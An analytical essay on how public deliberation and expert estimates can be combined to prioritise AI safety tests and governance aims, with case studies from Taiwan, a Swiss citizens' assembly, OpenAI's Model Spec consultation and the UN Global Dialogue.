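The value of a safety test depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how much of it the test would prevent. The public can judge how bad the harm would be and say who should be protected, but estimating how likely the harm is and how much of it the test would prevent requires expertise.

Bachmann and colleagues' discussion of data labelling helps explain why the two kinds of judgement need different treatment. Epistemic voting assumes that a question has a correct answer and that each vote is an imperfect report of it. If three experts are each right 80% of the time about whether a model can help build a weapon, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The majority will be less accurate if the experts have all read the same papers. There may be no correct answer to how bad a harm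 would be. If disabled people rate the loss of benefits as far worse than others do, averaging everyone's ratings hides that difference, which a decision-maker needs to know about.

One way to combine the two is to put public weights on expert estimates:

score = severity × chance of harm × share of harm prevented

In this invented example, the public rates the severity of one serious incident of each kind, and the three tests cost the same:

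| Test | Severity (public) | Chance within a year (experts) | Share prevented (experts) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | 40 | 80% | 40% | 12.8 |
| Scam messages | 50 | 60% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Help with weapons | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |

The scores reverse the public's order of severity. The weapons test would still come last if the public doubled its rating for weapons, but it would come first, with a score of 15, if the experts raised their estimate of the chance from 5% to 30%. A developer in this position would learn more from better estimates than from a larger survey.

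Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense only if both groups judge the same event and a severity rating of 100 means twice as bad as 50. Ranks and approval shares do not show how many times worse one harm is than another. Ratings of "concern" are also unsuitable, because people probably take likelihood into account, which the formula would then count twice. An organiser could instead ask how many cases of one harm would be as bad as a single case of another.

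The formula also treats a 5% chance of a harm rated 100 as equal to a certain harm rated 5. Some people would give up much more to avoid the first, because the harm might be irreversible. This is another value judgement, so the organisers should put it to participants rather than leave it to the analyst.

### When public and expert rankings disagree

The main argument for letting the public's ranking override the experts' is that the public lives with the consequences. Whether a small chance of catastrophe is worse than a near-certain loss of privacy is not a technical question. Experts can also pass off a preference as a technical necessity. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers choosing a model's design can easily cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion, even though anyone can debate the design's consequences, such as its environmental impact.

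However, people may overlook dangers they have never heard of, and they see each question from their own position. In OpenAI's 2025 consultation, participants compared individual chatbot answers, and OpenAI notes that they could not tell from one conversation whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. A public ranking can also reflect recent news, which is a problem when a test may take a year to build.

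Which argument is better depends on why the rankings differ. To find out, an organiser could show participants the experts' estimates, along with their reasons and disagreements, and have them rank the risks again. If the public's ranking moves towards the experts', much of the difference was about facts. If it doesn't move, people either weigh the harms differently, which is a good reason to follow the public, or distrust the experts, which is a reason to find other experts first.

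Bachmann and colleagues describe two compromises other than public weights for choosing a model's design. Experts can remove the designs that would not work and let stakeholders choose from the rest, or stakeholders can remove the ones they find unacceptable and leave the final choice to experts. The first gives experts control of the list, so they need to publish their reasons, as with any other exclusion. The second gives the public less influence but protects it from the worst outcomes. A developer with five tests to build could also choose three by the combined score and two by the public's own ranking, much as Winterthur's committee split its budget between agreed aims and personal votes.

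### Taiwan's narrower question

Voting works poorly when the question is too broad. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, explains in a conversation archived on SayIt that asking people how they feel about AI governance gives poor results because the question is "just too vague". At an early event, the organisers instead had participants describe an ideal future with AI in 2040, then asked which immediate concerns were blocking it. Most people settled on online fraud, deepfakes, fake people and manipulation of the public. The event was part of a series that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *Alignment Assemblies*, traces to a partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project in May 2023.

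The new question made people compare concerns by how much each one stood in the way of something they wanted. It also favoured harms that were already happening. A dangerous capability that no AI system had yet would have been unlikely to rank above the fake celebrity advertisements that people were seeing every day.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs describes the next, larger stage in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. It sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid responses and selected people to match the population by gender, age and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 of them met online for an afternoon in 44 groups of about ten. They had a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and they questioned eight experts. According to Tang, an idea could advance only if its supporter convinced the other nine people in the group.

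Although Tang describes the participants as statistically the same as the wider population, they matched it only on the traits the ministry selected for, since 88% had a college degree or higher and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work.

### What an afternoon of discussion changed

The participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and the ministry counted ratings of 6 or more as support. These are some of the results:

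| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms detect AI-generated content | 86% | 89% |
| Users label AI-generated content | 92% | 90% |
| Government fines platforms heavily for harmful misuse of AI | 90% | 86% |
| Government suspends AI systems that break information standards | 90% | 84% |
| Platforms teach users to spot AI-generated content | 92% | 83% |
| Platforms disclose their algorithms | 83% | 56% |

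A government acting on the first survey could have required platforms to disclose their algorithms, believing that five in six people wanted it. Perhaps participants learned that disclosure might help fraudsters avoid detection.

The ministry reports how support changed for 15 proposals. Before the discussion, support ranged from 83% to 93%. Afterwards, it was 56% for the proposal on algorithms and between 79% and 90% for the other 14. The discussion revealed that one proposal had weaker support, but it did little to show which of the others people wanted first.

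Participants could also still agree with conflicting claims. After the discussion, 85% agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. Asking them to choose one would have been more useful to anyone drafting a law.

Opinions of AI became more mixed. The share of participants who saw positive effects on their daily lives rose by 9 percentage points to 77%, while the share who saw negative effects rose by 19 points to 35%. Scores on a short quiz also rose by about half a question. The comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the booklet, the experts or answering the same questions twice. It also measures support, so it does not show how discussion changes the order in which people would deal with several risks. An organiser could test this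 by giving participants a forced-choice ballot before and after the discussion, and giving the same two ballots to people who did not attend.

On 17 April, technology companies discussed the assembly's results with officials and responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models for government evaluation. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would ban fraudulent advertisements on online platforms and require advertisements to disclose deepfakes.

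Tang goes further, saying that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package of policies and the rest could live with it. Tang also says that the package became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. The law may well have contributed to that fall. It is harder to judge how much the assembly shaped the law, because the ministry says the draft matched public expectations but doesn't identify any clause that participants changed.

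### The Swiss assembly

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines a survey with a much longer discussion. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered. The survey included both ratings and a form of k-approval, in which respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* gives the leading priorities as shares of respondents:

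| Topic | Very or extremely concerned | Chose as a policy priority |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 65% | 68% |
| AI that is dangerous or out of control | 63% | 40% |
| Job losses | 59% | About 17% |

The last figure is an estimate, because the centre published it only as 9.1% of all answers and people gave about 1.9 answers each. Privacy led job losses by six points in the ratings and by about 51 points when people could choose only two priorities. The two-choice limit probably explains much of the difference, but the lists also had different options. Hacking and deepfakes, the two greatest concerns at 81% and 77%, had no option of their own on the second list, so some people worried about hacking may have chosen data protection.

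The organisers drew 40 people from the 177 respondents willing to attend, using a weighted lottery that balanced the group by age, sex, education and politics. The group met for four days in November 2025. It heard from experts and two members of parliament, then identified eight clusters of issues. On the third day, small groups argued for the five they considered most important. On the fourth day, participants drafted proposals and voted when they had to choose between them.

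The assembly chose five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI-generated content, and responsible practices. It chose work although few survey respondents had made it a priority, and data protection became part of responsible practices. Discussion may have drawn attention to people who could lose their jobs, but the 40 volunteers answered a different question from the survey's, so their choice is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

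The choice also required fewer trade-offs than it appears, because participants reduced eight clusters to five mainly by merging them and set aside only one as a separate theme. The report lists 20 proposals without ranking or costing them. They include a new federal office for AI, lasting research funds, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more money for sport and theatre. A government that could afford only five would have to choose them itself. A knapsack ballot with rough costs on the last afternoon would have given it more guidance.

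Participants valued the process. In an exit survey of 39 people, satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4 out of 11, and respondents on average viewed AI more favourably than before. The centre offers the proposals as a basis for academic and political debate, and no public body had agreed in advance to respond to them.

### What decision-makers did with the results

The organisers of the Paris consultation passed its five priority areas to the 2025 summit. Some of the requests listed by The Future Society were specific enough to check later, such as a report card on companies' commitments, a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), who both work with institutions that helped to organise the consultation, described it in *Civil Society* two weeks after the summit but did not credit it with any particular decision. They criticised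 world leaders for concentrating on their own countries' AI industries, and noted that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the final declaration.

Broad priorities make such influence hard to trace, because the summit would have discussed global governance anyway.

OpenAI's 2025 consultation is easier to follow because it concerned the text of one document. Each participant judged 5 to 20 prompts, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the existing Model Spec. That is fairly high agreement, since OpenAI had picked prompts on which people might reasonably differ. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

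OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the document. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the document closer to people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model then checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as the importance people placed on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read answers from a much larger group.

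Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules near the top of the document's hierarchy. Some of these reasons are good. But participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood them. The company acknowledges that a largely automated process may lack legitimacy. OpenAI also chose the prompts, which limited what the public could raise.

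At the United Nations, the difficulty is scale. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* states that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, so members of the public could contribute only through organisations.

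The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement that the co-chairs found: AI's promise weighed against its risks, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Hardly any delegate would oppose any of these, and the list does not rank them, so diplomats seem to have the same problem as survey organisers.

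The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must also lead talks between governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance, in time for a UN review that September. A ranking from citizens' assemblies could inform those talks if it arrived early enough and covered the same options.

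Campaigners are trying to create a route for public input into UN discussions of AI governance. Connected by Data (2026) and its partners launched a Citizens' Track during the Geneva meeting. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) asks for public input into the agenda, a place in the meetings for a transnational assembly, and a record of how public contributions shaped the discussion. The UN has not promised to meet these requests.

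### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that consultations like these make decisions look democratic without changing who holds power. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, praise the breadth of the UN's consultation, in which civil society made the largest share of written submissions. But they find it unclear how the organisers would use those submissions, and note that the dialogue cannot enforce anything. Researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so more consultation may mainly delay action. Participants in a planning workshop hosted by Connected by Data also worried that meetings open to all "stakeholders" often favour those with money and specialised knowledge.

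The usual reply is that a company that promises in advance to answer each leading result by a certain date, with reasons, can no longer quietly ignore the ones it dislikes. People can also read the promise before deciding whether to give up a weekend to take part. Davies offers a favourable case from 2025, when England's education department commissioned classroom discussions on generative AI. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, many of them stressing their relationships with teachers, and the department changed its standards for AI products in schools. Davies's organisation worked on the project, so an independent account would be stronger evidence.

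A promise to respond is still a weak constraint. OpenAI kept its promise to answer the 2023 ranking without committing to any specific test. An organisation that knows it must reply may also choose questions whose answers cannot embarrass it.

Two additions would make it harder for the organisation to meet its commitment with a polite reply that changes nothing. It could publish its draft plan before the vote, so that anyone can compare it with the final plan. It could also agree to follow the result by default and allow exceptions only for reasons it named beforehand, such as illegality or a cost above a stated limit. Even with both additions, the organisation would still choose the question and the exceptions. To share power, it would have to let participants help set the agenda or give them the final say over a decision, such as how to spend a tenth of the safety testing budget.
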